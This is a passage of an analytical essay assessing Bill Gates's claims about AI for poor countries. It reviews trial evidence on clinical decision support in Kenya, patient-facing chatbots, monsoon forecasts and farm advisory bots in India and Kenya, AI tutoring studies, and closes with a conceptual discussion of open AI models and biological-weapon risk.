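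Most economists would accept this reasoning, but Gates overstates the conclusion. He writes that the temperature will stop rising "only" when cheaper alternatives replace every activity that causes emissions. Governments can also ban a polluting product or make it more expensive, and the European Union already charges its power stations and heavy industry for their carbon emissions. Gates also says the world has cut "projected emissions" by more than 40% in a decade, which is a fall in forecasts of future emissions, not in actual emissions.

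### AI for people who cannot pay

Gates applies the same argument to health care, where he says the market alone "won't and can't" bring AI to everyone who needs it. The Gates Foundation's *Goalkeepers 2026 Report* (2026) extends the argument to AI in general and warns that the market will produce AI designed by and for the world's richest people.

The parallel with climate change is looser than Gates suggests. The cement buyer ignores damage to other people, whereas an AI company ignores people who badly need its product but have little money. A correct diagnosis may matter a great deal to a mother in Chad and still earn the company only a few cents. Many economists would call that inequality rather than market failure, since even a perfectly working market serves those who can pay.

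Some true market failures apply here. A child who gets treatment for an infection is less likely to pass it on, so the neighbours benefit without paying. Language data has a similar problem. Recording and transcribing an African language with few speakers costs a lot, but once the data is public any developer can use it, so each company would rather let another pay. Suzman told Pollard that AI must work well in all local languages, not just English and, to some extent, Mandarin. About $100 million of the foundation's pledge goes to such data sets.

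Gates's argument about the limits of markets is convincing for the local support that AI needs, but weaker for the underlying models. Mobile phones reached many poor villages mainly because companies could make money there. Serving one more person with a chatbot costs little, and AI companies already give basic versions away. But a clinic needs more than a free chatbot. The Gates Foundation's *Five things to know about how AI can benefit everyone* (2026) lists local languages, local data and local expertise as the requirements, and these are expensive to supply and hard to charge for.

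It also relates to his first footnote, because if companies won't pay for the local work, governments and donors must, and many of them have just cut their budgets.

### The climate memo and AI's electricity

When money is short, spending on the climate competes with spending on health. Gates wrote about this in "Three Tough Truths About Climate", a memo he published in late October 2025, shortly before the UN climate summit in Brazil. He argued that climate change would hurt the poorest people most but would not end humanity. He wanted leaders to judge their policies by how much they improve people's lives, and to pay less attention to temperature targets. The letter has one sentence about the memo and does not mention the dispute that followed.

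President Trump treated the memo as an admission that Gates had been wrong about climate change. Michael Mann, a climate scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, objected that Gates had it backwards, because nothing threatens poor countries more than the climate crisis. Gates said that he still considered climate change a serious problem and that Trump had badly misread him.

Gates continues that defence in the letter, warning that unchecked climate change will join poverty and disease as a cause of enormous suffering. He promises to give more than ever to climate work while also giving more to children's health. His fortune lets him do both, but an aid ministry with a shrinking budget has to choose. The memo was more useful for making that choice because it at least proposed a test. Gates's test favours vaccines, which save lives soon and at low cost. Mann's objection carries more weight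 over several decades, as the damage from each year's emissions builds up.

The letter also leaves out AI's own energy use. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and expected their consumption to roughly double by 2030. AI accounts for only part of that consumption, and it may help to cut emissions elsewhere. But where nobody charges for carbon, the owner of a data centre that runs on coal or gas doesn't pay for the harm its emissions cause, just as the builder buying ordinary cement doesn't.

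## AI in the delivery of health care

Gates expects AI to speed up the discovery of new treatments and to help treat patients directly. In the letter, which Pringle reprinted, he predicts that "always-available, high-quality medical advice will improve medicine by every measure." He wants every patient and clinician to have such advice, and countries short of medical staff to get it at the same time as everyone else. But he admits developers still have to make AI more reliable and let doctors and nurses check and override it. He also says it must fully support even less common African languages, and that governments must lead its introduction.

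Better advice could save many lives in poor countries. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the average for rich countries (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). The paper also cites an estimate that 60% of the deaths that health care could have prevented in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who reached a clinic or hospital but received inadequate care.

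Gates says little in the letter about how AI will help discover treatments. In August he wrote that AI could search huge amounts of scientific literature, find patterns that people miss and pick out the most promising experiments. Drug companies also use AI to choose which protein to target and to design molecules. The most advanced drugs found with AI's help have reached Phase 3, the large patient trials that are normally the last step before a company applies for approval. But finding a molecule is only the start of a process that often takes ten years or more, and better algorithms can't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for a year.

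### What happens during a visit

AI Consult is the best-studied example of AI in an African clinic. Penda Health, a private chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, built the tool into its electronic patient records using OpenAI's GPT-4o model. Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship instead of a medical degree. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool works.

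Suppose a mother brings in a child with a cough. The officer types in the symptoms, the temperature, a diagnosis and a prescription. After each important field is finished, the software sends the model the notes so far, without the child's name, and a summary of the relevant guidelines. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action within about three seconds. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the officer may ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the officer has to acknowledge before going on.

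If the officer has prescribed an antibiotic for what looks like a viral infection, the pop-up might suggest dropping the antibiotic. The officer always makes the final decision, and can either keep the prescription or change it, in which case the model checks the new one.

This can go wrong at several points. The model works only from what the officer has typed, so a question that nobody asked the mother may never come up. Penda made the model give a red alert when vital signs such as temperature were missing. Penda tried to do the same for gaps in the patient's history, but the model raised so many alerts that officers might have stopped reading them, so Penda relaxed the rule. Some officers used to write their notes after sending the patient to collect the medicine, so the advice came too late to be useful.

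The model can also misread the notes. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports on an earlier version, which officers called up by pressing a button. Physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024 and found invented or inaccurate content in 3.4% of the model's responses. In one case the model took "FGC", an officer's shorthand for "fair general condition", to mean "female genital circumcision". In another it treated a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, without allowing for Nairobi's altitude.

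The model gave potentially harmful advice in 115 of those visits (7.8%), and officers adopted at least part of it in 67 of them. Follow-up reviews found no patients harmed by this advice. The model also reduced a risk in the officer's original notes in 118 visits. Reviewers found the advice helpful in 86% of all visits, but officers changed nothing in 62%. The comparison is imperfect because good advice sometimes only confirms what the officer had planned.

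These results make Gates's condition about checking and overriding look harder to meet than he suggests. In Agweyu and colleagues' later trial, experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the newer version and considered 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. But officers fully followed only 20% and ignored 23%, and the experts thought the officer's choice to follow or ignore the advice was justified in just 28% of cases. Clinicians who are free to override the AI still need the expertise to know when to do so, and the reason for bringing in AI is that this expertise is scarce.

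### Better records, but not yet better health

Penda has tested the newer version twice. In the first study, from January to April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its officers. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics and had independent physicians grade the records of 5,666 of them, without knowing which officers had the tool. Officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14.

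Patients in the AI group did not clearly do better. About eight days after the visit, 3.8% of them said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference small enough to be due to chance. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis, which is a reason for some caution, though the researchers published this disappointing result.

The second study was a randomised controlled trial with patients' health as its main outcome. Agweyu and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, and 103 clinical officers treated them at 16 clinics. The researchers counted a treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with the same problem, needed emergency or more advanced care, or suffered an error such as a missed diagnosis or a dangerous prescription. Six Kenyan family physicians judged the cases without knowing which officers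 had used AI.

| Outcome | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| Hospital admission or death | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Median satisfaction score | 4 | 4 |
| Median length of visit | 11 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Average spending on antibiotics | $3.71 | $3.85 |

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI, but after adjusting for differences between clinics and between officers, the researchers estimated that AI lowered the odds of failure by 23%. The results probably differ because the two groups' patients were distributed very differently across the clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group but only 9% of the comparison group, so a clinic with unusually sick patients could distort the raw figures. The adjusted estimate is still uncertain, as the data are compatible with anything from a 45% reduction in the odds to an 8% increase.

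The trial therefore did not settle whether AI improves patients' health. The researchers had designed it to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, which was ambitious because some failures have nothing to do with the officer's decisions. They later calculated that detecting a modest effect on rare outcomes such as death would require more than 100,000 patients, and decided not to extend the trial.

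As in the first study, the records improved. Experts who read the notes of 2,000 visits were more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan when the officer had AI. Some of that improvement could be in the writing rather than the care, because the software let officers copy the model's suggestions into their notes. The care may also have improved, and the trial may have been too small to detect the benefit. But the researchers found no clear difference in how often officers prescribed antibiotics correctly, diagnosed high blood pressure or spotted malnourished children. If AI had greatly improved the officers' decisions, some of those measures should have improved, although the numbers were small for a few of them.

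A benefit may also be harder to show at Penda because it already audited its officers and gave them feedback. An older set of automatic reminders had raised their compliance with guidelines from 40% to over 90%. A badly run rural clinic has more errors to prevent, but it may have no electronic records and nobody to persuade the staff to use the tool. In the first month of Penda's rollout, officers who could see the red alerts resolved only slightly more problems than officers whose alerts were hidden. The gap widened after Penda began coaching them and showing them how they compared with their colleagues.

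Running the model cost about four cents per patient, not counting computers, internet connections and coaching. The researchers estimated that officers with AI spent 15 cents less per patient on antibiotics. A poor country could probably afford the model itself, though the full cost is higher.

### When patients ask the chatbot themselves

Gates also wants patients to get AI advice directly, without a clinician checking it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested this kind of use with 1,298 British adults. Each participant read a description of a patient, named the likely conditions and decided what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three AI models or whatever they would normally use, usually a search engine or their own knowledge.

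When the researchers gave the full descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 35% of the time, which was worse than the comparison group, and they were no better than that group at deciding how urgently to seek help.

The conversations show why. In 16 of the 30 the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important information. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of all conversations, but they also suggested wrong ones, and people often picked those. When two people described the symptoms of a brain bleed in very similar words, one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

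The participants imagined an illness and used models that are now well out of date, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to today's chatbots. The gap between the information a model can provide and what people get from it matters more. When the researchers had AI models play the patients, the models got better results than the real people did. A company that tests its chatbot only on simulated patients will probably overestimate its safety.

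OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for medical questions, two days before Gates published his letter. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 written cases, each in 16 variations, asking how urgently the patient needed care. In 52% of its responses to emergencies, the chatbot advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to hospital at once. It also advised seeing a doctor in 65% of the cases where the patient could safely have stayed at home.

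The first of those figures drew a lot of attention, but it comes from only four cases covering two conditions. Most of the errors involved a single asthma attack. In a separate check on textbook emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions, ChatGPT Health got every response right. It seems less reliable when the danger lies in how an illness is developing. Irrelevant details could also cause errors. When a patient admitted to thinking about taking a lot of pills, a banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses, but once the researchers added normal blood test results, it appeared in none.

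In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) argued that the test itself produced many of the errors. Ramaswamy and colleagues had made the chatbot choose one of four letters and forbidden it to ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested six leading models on the same four emergencies, though they did not test ChatGPT Health itself. With the original instructions, the models underestimated the urgency in 17% of responses. When the models could answer in their own words, the rate rose to 50%. But all of those apparent errors were advice to see a doctor the same day. The four-point scale had no option for that, so the graders counted it as "within 24 to 48 hours".

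This makes the 52% figure a poor estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies, but their advice could still be dangerous, because an appointment this afternoon may be too late for someone who is struggling to breathe. Error rates were lower for the earlier triage tools covered by the systematic review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*. The studies it included found that the tools underestimated urgency in 2% to 17% of cases, and none reported serious harm caused by AI.

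A chatbot that asks the right questions might avoid some of the trouble that Bean and colleagues found. Google researchers tested this in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026). They randomly assigned American adults who were about to see a doctor to either a plain chatbot or one that first asked about their symptoms and history and then helped them plan their questions. In surveys after the conversations, 74% of those who used the chatbot that asked questions first felt well prepared, compared with 57% of those who used the plain one. Both chatbots used the same model, so the difference came from how Google set up the conversation.

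But the patients' feeling prepared doesn't show that their health improved. Doctors graded some of the conversations, and their grades didn't correlate significantly with how the patients felt. Google was also testing its own product. Only 802 of the 5,960 people who enrolled had a conversation the researchers could use, so the participants were probably keener than most.

Gates's plan to give AI to clinicians is better supported than his plan to give it directly to patients. At Penda, a trained person examines the patient, chooses what to tell the model and can reject a bad answer, while a sick person at home has to do all of this alone.

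### African languages and the role of governments

Even the Penda studies provide little evidence on whether AI can work in African languages. Kenyan clinicians normally write their notes in English, whatever language the patient speaks, so those in the studies had in effect already translated for the model. A patient using a chatbot alone would not have that help. According to allAfrica's *Gates Foundation Commits U.S.$1 Billion to Help Build and Deliver Equitable AI* (2026), more than 90% of the data that developers used to train early language models came from English sources.

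Health workers who visit people in their villages need the language support more than officers in a Nairobi clinic do, and they have less medical training. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash et al., 2025) sets out a plan to record such workers' conversations with patients in two districts of Rwanda and to study whether AI could improve their decisions about treatment and referral. This is a stricter test than translated exam questions, because people describe pain in local idioms, talk over each other and leave sentences unfinished, and speech-to-text software can lose an important detail before it reaches the medical model.

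Penda is also weak evidence about government leadership, because it is a private company. Kenya's health ministry approved Penda's first study, but the medical device regulator decided that AI Consult fell outside its remit. A private clinic could therefore use the tool routinely without the regulator having assessed its safety.

Rwanda is closer to what Gates has in mind. In April 2025 it launched a national centre that uses live health data and AI to improve services, and Gates toured it with the health minister in July 2026, according to allAfrica's *Bill Gates Visits Rwanda's Health Intelligence Centre* (2026). A government that can see what is happening in its clinics is better able to notice when an AI tool starts giving bad advice.

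### The Gates Foundation's programme

Rwanda is also the first country in Horizon 1000, the foundation's $50 million programme with OpenAI. The sum covers technology and technical support as well as money, and the partners aim to reach 1,000 clinics and the communities around them by 2028, according to OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026). That comes to about $50,000 a clinic. GeekWire reported at the launch that the tools are meant to help staff record patients' details, judge urgency, arrange referrals and follow-up, and find medical information in local languages. Both organisations said the tools would support health workers rather than replace them.

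The foundation has since pledged much more, $1 billion for AI, and plans to spend about 40% of it on health, or roughly $400 million over two years. The health money will go towards diagnosis, advice for frontline staff, care for mothers and newborns, and drug and vaccine discovery. Suzman said that savings from AI could not make up for governments' cuts to global health (Bishop, 2026, *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*).

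allAfrica's *Bill Gates Urges Early AI Rollout in Africa to Narrow Health Gap* (2026) reported that Gates, speaking in Rwanda in July 2026, warned that health inequality would deepen if AI came to Africa only after richer countries had benefited. Poor countries have often waited years for new vaccines and medicines, so his impatience is understandable. But because of the delay, other people had already tested those products by the time they arrived.

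Rhodri Davies, who runs the site Why Philanthropy Matters, wanted the foundation to give more detail about its safeguards, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Gates CEO* (2026). The article also noted that many of the AI tools were still largely untested. Since then, the Penda trial has somewhat strengthened the evidence that one such tool is safe, but it has not shown that patients recover any better.

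Horizon 1000's headline target is to reach 1,000 clinics, which it could do without making anyone healthier. OpenAI said that it would judge success by what improves care, and a programme this large is an unusually good chance to measure that. The partners can't start everywhere at once, so they could choose at random which clinics get the tools first, then compare the health of patients there with that of patients at clinics still waiting. The Penda researchers needed more than 100,000 patients to determine whether AI prevents deaths and hospital admissions, and 1,000 clinics would probably see that many within weeks.

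## AI advice for farmers and tutoring for pupils

Gates expects AI to reach poor farmers even faster than it reaches poor patients. In August, he wrote that farming is where he sees AI's quickest effect in low-income countries. In Pringle's copy of the letter, Gates predicts that AI will soon give poor farmers better advice on weather, prices, crop diseases and soil than the richest farmers get today.

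Gates compares the poor farmers of the near future with the rich farmers of today, so he could be right even if rich farmers stay ahead. A large farm in Iowa may already pay for a private weather service, send its soil to a laboratory and keep an agronomist on call. A chatbot can supply much of an agronomist's general knowledge, but it can't replace a soil test. Weather has by far the best evidence of his four subjects.

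### From rain gauges to harvests

An Indian farmer without irrigation must decide when to sow. If he sows after the first showers and two dry weeks follow, his seedlings die and he has to buy seed again. If he waits too long, he loses part of the growing season.

A forecast can help a farmer only if somebody measures the weather and a model turns the measurements into a prediction for the farmer's area. The farmer must then receive the prediction in words they understand, believe it, and have the money, land and labour to act on it. Even then, a flood or a fall in prices can wipe out the gain.

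AI mostly improves the second step, forecasting. Traditional models simulate the physics of the atmosphere on supercomputers that poor countries can rarely afford. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that some low-income countries' forecasts for tomorrow are worse than rich countries' forecasts for a week ahead. AI models instead learn from past weather and need far less computing power.

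Masiwal and colleagues tested six AI models and one leading physics-based model on predicting when the monsoon starts in central India. In forecasts up to 15 days ahead, most models' errors were about two days smaller than those of a guess based on past averages. Beyond that, most did no better than the guess, though a few were still useful at about three weeks. The physics-based model was among the best, so AI's main advantage is its lower cost.

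Researchers could run this test in India because the country has daily rainfall records going back to 1901. Many African countries have far fewer gauges and shorter records, which makes it harder to tell when a model is wrong. The test was coarse, since the researchers compared forecasts with rainfall over squares roughly 400 kilometres across.

Past averages are a weak benchmark because farmers know more than the averages show. In one region, the monsoon has a 9% chance of starting in the week after 26 June based on past averages, mainly because it has usually started by then. But a farmer who has seen no steady rain by 26 June knows that the monsoon is late that year. In *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026) built a statistical model that estimates the chance as such a farmer would. It divides the 9%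 by the share of years in which the rains come after that date, roughly one in five, and gets 42%.

At longer range, the AI models alone couldn't reliably beat this simple calculation, so the researchers combined the calculation with two AI models, giving each source more weight at the range where it was most accurate. They scored the forecasts by the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened. One week ahead, the combination scored about 15% better than the calculation alone. Its advantage shrank at longer range but lasted out to four weeks.

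### Whether farmers act on the forecasts

India's agriculture ministry sent the combined forecasts to 38 million farmers in 2025. The monsoon reached the south early that year and then stalled for almost three weeks, and the forecasts predicted the pause. The University of Chicago's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change* calls the programme a "paradigm shift", though researchers at the university had helped build the forecasts.

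The messages gave probabilities because farmers differ in how much risk they can bear. A man with a salaried brother may plant despite a 30% chance of a false start, while a widow with no savings may wait, so a single instruction to plant or wait would suit only one of them.

IANS's *Govt deploys AI tools to improve crop productivity, farmer livelihoods* reports that 31% to 52% of farmers in follow-up phone surveys in two states said they had adjusted their planting decisions. The result is encouraging, but the surveys had no comparison group, and farmers adjust their planting to the weather every year.

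Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2024), in *The value of forecasts*, provide stronger evidence from a randomised controlled trial in 250 villages in Telangana, in southern India. They gave farmers in 100 villages a forecast of the monsoon about 40 days ahead, offered insurance in 50 villages, and left the other 100 with neither as a comparison group. The forecast came from a German climate institute and isn't described as AI, but the trial still shows what a good forecast can do.

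J-PAL, a network of economists that runs such trials, summarizes the results in *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India*. Farmers moved their expectations 27% closer to the forecast date, so they trusted it only in part. Those who learned that the rains would come later than they expected cultivated 22% less land, and more of them seem to have run a business off the farm. Those who got better news than they expected planted 21% more land. Households with the forecast spent about 7% more per person on food than the comparison group.

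Profits were much harder to interpret because severe floods hit the area. Profits moved in the same direction as planting decisions only when the researchers left out the flooded farms. Without those farms, farmers who got bad news earned an estimated $341 less and those who got good news earned an estimated $493 more, but both estimates were imprecise.

A farmer who earns less after a warning may still have made the right decision, because he also risked less. Aitken and colleagues therefore argue that one season's yields are a poor test of a forecast and that researchers should check whether farmers change their decisions. That check works only if farmers understand the forecast, since someone who reads a 60% chance of rain as a promise will also change his plans. The extra spending on food in Telangana is more convincing evidence because it shows that households were living better.

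But the researchers ran the trial in a year when the forecast was extremely accurate. In checks against the past 50 years, it was right about 73% of the time, so farmers would get a wrong forecast in roughly one year in four. The trial can't show how much harm a wrong forecast would do, or whether farmers would trust the next one.

India has since made AI forecasts part of its official weather service. In May 2026 its meteorological department launched weekly forecasts, up to four weeks ahead, for 3,196 blocks (subdivisions of districts) (Mukherjee, 2026, *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model*). The department's separate, long-standing forecast of the monsoon's arrival in Kerala, at India's southern tip, was nine days off this year. Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth (2026), in *When the rains miss ‘Ashar’*, argue that if the error is that large for a whole state, it will be larger still for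 a single field. The Kerala error is little evidence about the new system, but they are right that a forecast for a smaller area isn't automatically more accurate.

Telangana plans to send the new forecasts as voice notes and pictures as well as texts, which should help farmers who can't read. Evidence Action's *AI Access Initiative supports Telangana's AI weather advisory for farmers* names Development Innovation Lab-India as the evaluator. Members of that lab helped design the 2025 forecasts, so an outside evaluation would also be useful.

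### Chatbots that answer farmers' questions

A chatbot lets a farmer ask why her own maize is turning yellow, whereas a forecast goes out to everyone in an area. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes five trial services in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. Software turns the farmer's speech into text and translates it. A language model then looks up vetted farming documents and data on weather, soil and markets to produce an answer, which more software translates and reads aloud. As with patients, the software may transcribe a key word incorrectly, such as the name of a pest.

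In a study of 800 farmers, the share who would strongly recommend these services was about 60 percentage points higher than the share of critics. However, the Gates Foundation helped run the project, and farmers can like advice that doesn't help their crops.

Farmer.Chat, a chatbot from the non-profit Digital Green, got a similar score in 60 Decibels' *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025), a phone survey of 450 users in Kenya. Of those users, 96% said their farming had improved. But when the researchers checked the actions farmers reported against the app's actual advice, only 49% matched even partly. Some of the improvement farmers credited to the app may therefore have had other causes.

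The survey also raises doubts about whether such apps reach the poorest farmers. Half of those interviewed had been to university or a polytechnic, and 72% were men. Some complained that they couldn't use the app when they had no money for mobile data. One woman sent a photograph of a diseased avocado and learned that the app didn't cover avocados. Trust is another obstacle, as 45% named friends, family or neighbours as a source of farming information they trust, and only 17% named text messages.

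Abate (2025), in *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI*, registered a randomised trial of Farmer.Chat in 600 Kenyan villages. The trial runs until March 2027 and will measure farmers' knowledge, practices, harvests and income over two seasons. Until its results are available, Gates's claim about chatbots rests mostly on what satisfied users say.

Older phone services give some idea of what to expect. Cole, Goldberg and colleagues randomised the rollout of one such service among 13,675 rice farmers in eastern India. *The impact of digital agricultural extension service* (2025) reports a modest rise in yields and a large fall in the likelihood of losing the crop, mostly in places hit by certain kinds of bad weather. Two of its authors work for Precision Development, which provides such advice. Raissa Fabregas, Michael Kremer and Frank Schilbach pooled earlier trials in *Science*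 in 2019 and found that digital advice raised yields by about 4%.

A 4% gain is well worth having when a message costs almost nothing, but it is far below the large increase in output that Gates predicted in August. AI may do better than recorded messages because it can answer follow-up questions, but farmers still have to pay for the fertiliser it recommends.

Advice on prices has a similar limit. Marcel Fafchamps and Bart Minten tested a service that texted farmers market prices, weather and crop tips in 100 Indian villages, and in 2012 they reported no significant effect on the prices farmers received. A farmer who has no truck, or who owes money to the local trader, gains little from knowing that onions sell for more in the next town.

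The letter next says that the foundation has committed $1.4 billion to farmers facing extreme weather. The foundation announced the commitment in November 2025 and plans to spend the money over four years in sub-Saharan Africa and Asia. Digital advice is only one part of the commitment, though a reader could easily take it all as money for AI advice. The money also covers hardier crops and livestock and work on soil health. This mix makes sense because a drought warning is more useful to a farmer who can get drought-tolerant seed.

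### What Gates saw in New Jersey

The letter has one short paragraph on education. Gates says AI makes possible the personalised learning people have long dreamed of, which will keep pupils motivated. He has seen it in New Jersey and thinks it will be "game changing" once it spreads around the world. He mentions no risk to learning.

He was almost certainly referring to Newark, where he visited First Avenue School in 2024. Pupils there use Khanmigo, a chatbot tutor that the non-profit Khan Academy built on OpenAI's models. The Gates Foundation has long funded Khan Academy. A visitor can't tell whether pupils are learning more than they would have without the chatbot. Gates gives no test results from Newark, and the best trials of AI tutoring took place elsewhere.

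The hope behind AI tutoring goes back to the psychologist Benjamin Bloom, who reported in 1984 that pupils with a personal tutor scored two standard deviations above pupils in an ordinary class. That would lift an average pupil above 98% of the class. Later research found much smaller gains. In 2020, Andre Nickow, Philip Oreopoulos and Vincent Quan reviewed 96 trials and found that human tutoring had an average effect of 0.37 standard deviations, enough to lift an average pupil above about 64% of the class. An AI tutor that matched this smaller gain at low cost would still be remarkable.

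### Why a good tutor holds back the answer

Suppose a pupil has to solve 3x + 5 = 20. An ordinary chatbot shows all the steps and the answer, x = 5, which she can copy without understanding. A chatbot set up as a tutor asks what she could do to both sides to get rid of the 5. If she gets x = 8, it asks her to put 8 back into the equation and check whether it works. She learns the method through the effort of finding the mistake herself.

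Hamsa Bastani and colleagues compared the two kinds of chatbot in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024). They randomly assigned classes totalling nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school to practise mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a tutor version that gave hints, or with only their books and notes. All the pupils then sat an exam without AI. The table compares the two AI groups with the books-and-notes group.

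| Type of chatbot | Score in practice, with AI | Score in exam, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor that gives hints | 127% higher | No clear difference |

Pupils with the ordinary chatbot often just asked for the answer. They did worse in the exam but didn't realise that they had learned less. The tutor version, which gave hints instead of answers, prevented most of this harm. Pupils who used it did more than twice as well in practice as those who had only books, but learned no more. The tutor also had correct solutions and teachers' advice built in, while the ordinary chatbot often made mistakes, so withholding answers wasn't the only difference between them.

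Ten days after the letter came out, the OECD made the same distinction between better work and better learning in its *Digital Education Outlook 2026*. According to the Criminal Law Library Blog's summary, pupils who use general-purpose AI may hand in better work without a matching gain in long-term learning. A teacher who marks only homework could therefore overestimate how much AI helps pupils learn.

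### Trials in which pupils learned more

The most hopeful result for poor countries comes from a randomised trial that Martín De Simone and colleagues at the World Bank ran in Benin City, Nigeria, and describe in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (2025). Secondary pupils in a six-week after-school English programme worked with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot while teachers guided the sessions. Their English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations compared with pupils who weren't offered the programme.

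This was a large gain for six weeks, and the pupils used an ordinary chatbot rather than one built to withhold answers. It probably worked because teachers set the tasks and kept pupils on them. But the comparison group had no extra lessons, so the trial measures the effect of the whole programme, including the additional hours and the teachers' attention. A third group with teachers but no chatbot would have shown how much the AI contributed.

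AI can also help the tutor instead of the pupil. In *Tutor CoPilot* (2024), Rose Wang and colleagues at Stanford gave human tutors an AI assistant that suggested what to ask or explain next. In a trial with 900 tutors and 1,800 American pupils, pupils whose tutors had the assistant were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and pupils of the weakest tutors gained 9 points. The assistant cost about $20 per tutor a year. The tests were short and given at the end of a lesson, so they are weak evidence of how much pupils remembered months later.

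Google and the British company Eedi gave the AI a larger role in a 2025 trial. Google's model wrote the messages to pupils, and a human tutor checked each one before sending it. Pupils with this help solved 66% of the first problems on their next topic, compared with 61% for those with human tutors alone. The trial had only 165 pupils, and Google was testing its own model, but doing better on a new topic is a good sign that pupils had learned something they could use again.

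Gregory Kestin and colleagues (2025) reported the largest effects. In their study, Harvard physics students learned more than twice as much from a carefully designed AI tutor as from a well-taught class, in less time, and felt more motivated. But the 194 students took their tests right after each lesson, and Harvard students are not typical of the pupils Gates wants to reach.

None of these trials isolates the effect of personalisation, the part of AI tutoring that Gates praises. Angel Chung, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested it in a 2026 study of high-school pupils in Taiwan who were learning to program. All the pupils had an AI tutor, but for half of them an algorithm also chose each practice problem to suit their progress. That half scored about 0.15 standard deviations higher on the final exam, a much smaller gain than people had long hoped personalised tutoring would bring.

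### Motivation and critical thinking

Gates's claim about motivation has the weakest support. Laurence Holt pointed out in *Education Next* in 2024 that the makers of online mathematics programmes, including Khan Academy, often reported good results for pupils who used them as recommended, but only about 5% of pupils did so. Those pupils were probably already the most motivated. A chatbot may be more engaging than a page of exercises, but pupils who avoid the exercises can still choose not to use it.

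By August, Gates had become worried about AI's effect on learning. He wrote that AI will let people learn more than ever, but that it "could also lead to many people learning less" (quoted in Walsh, 2026, *Bill Gates’ Stark Warning on AI in Education*). Walsh's employer, Education Week, receives money from the Gates Foundation, which spent $275 million on American schools in 2024.

Gates cited a 2025 study that linked heavier AI use to weaker critical thinking, especially among the young. His description fits Michael Gerlich's survey of 666 people in Britain. Gates called the finding preliminary, which is fair because a survey like this can't show whether AI use weakens critical thinking. People who dislike hard thinking may simply use AI more. The Turkish trial is much better evidence that AI can cause harm, but it measured how well pupils learned particular mathematics lessons, not their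 critical thinking.

In August, Gates proposed a remedy close to what the trials support. He wants AI to explain a new idea fully at first, then hold back the answer when it checks whether the pupil has understood. He also thinks AI can free teachers to work with pupils one to one or in small groups.

A school can choose a tutor that works this way, but it can't stop a pupil from asking an ordinary chatbot for the answer at home. The better tutor is also more frustrating to use when homework is due the next morning. Exams and classwork done without AI would give pupils a reason to use it anyway, and would show teachers who had learned the material. Many schools in poor countries face a more basic obstacle. They have no computers, internet connection or teachers willing to stay after school, all of which the Nigerian pupils had.

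## Whether open AI models could help a small group make a biological weapon

A chatbot that can help a farmer understand crop disease can also teach biology to someone who wants to kill people. Gates wrote one sentence about this danger, which Pringle quotes. He imagines a "non-government group" using "open source AI tools" to "design" a biological weapon, and all three terms are vaguer than they look.

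A "non-government group" could be two angry students, a rich cult, or a cell that includes a trained virologist. Beginners would need help with nearly everything. A trained scientist already has the basic skills and would want AI to help with harder problems or speed up the work. Researchers have mostly tested beginners working alone, who are easier to recruit for studies but may not be the people to worry about most. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five worrying uses of Claude by scientists, which Anthropic disclosed in September.

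"Open source AI tools" covers both open-weight chat models and specialised models that design proteins and other molecules. The word "design" fits the specialised models better, but most of the public debate and nearly all the experiments with people are about chat models.

### A design is not a weapon

A design is only one of the things a group needs to carry out a biological attack. Its members also have to want mass death and stay committed to it for months. They need materials, a place to work and enough laboratory skill. They then have to make the weapon without infecting themselves or attracting the police, and release it in a way that harms people. Companies that screen DNA orders, among others, might notice them. A group might also try to use a known pathogen, in which case AI's ability to design new ones would hardly matter.

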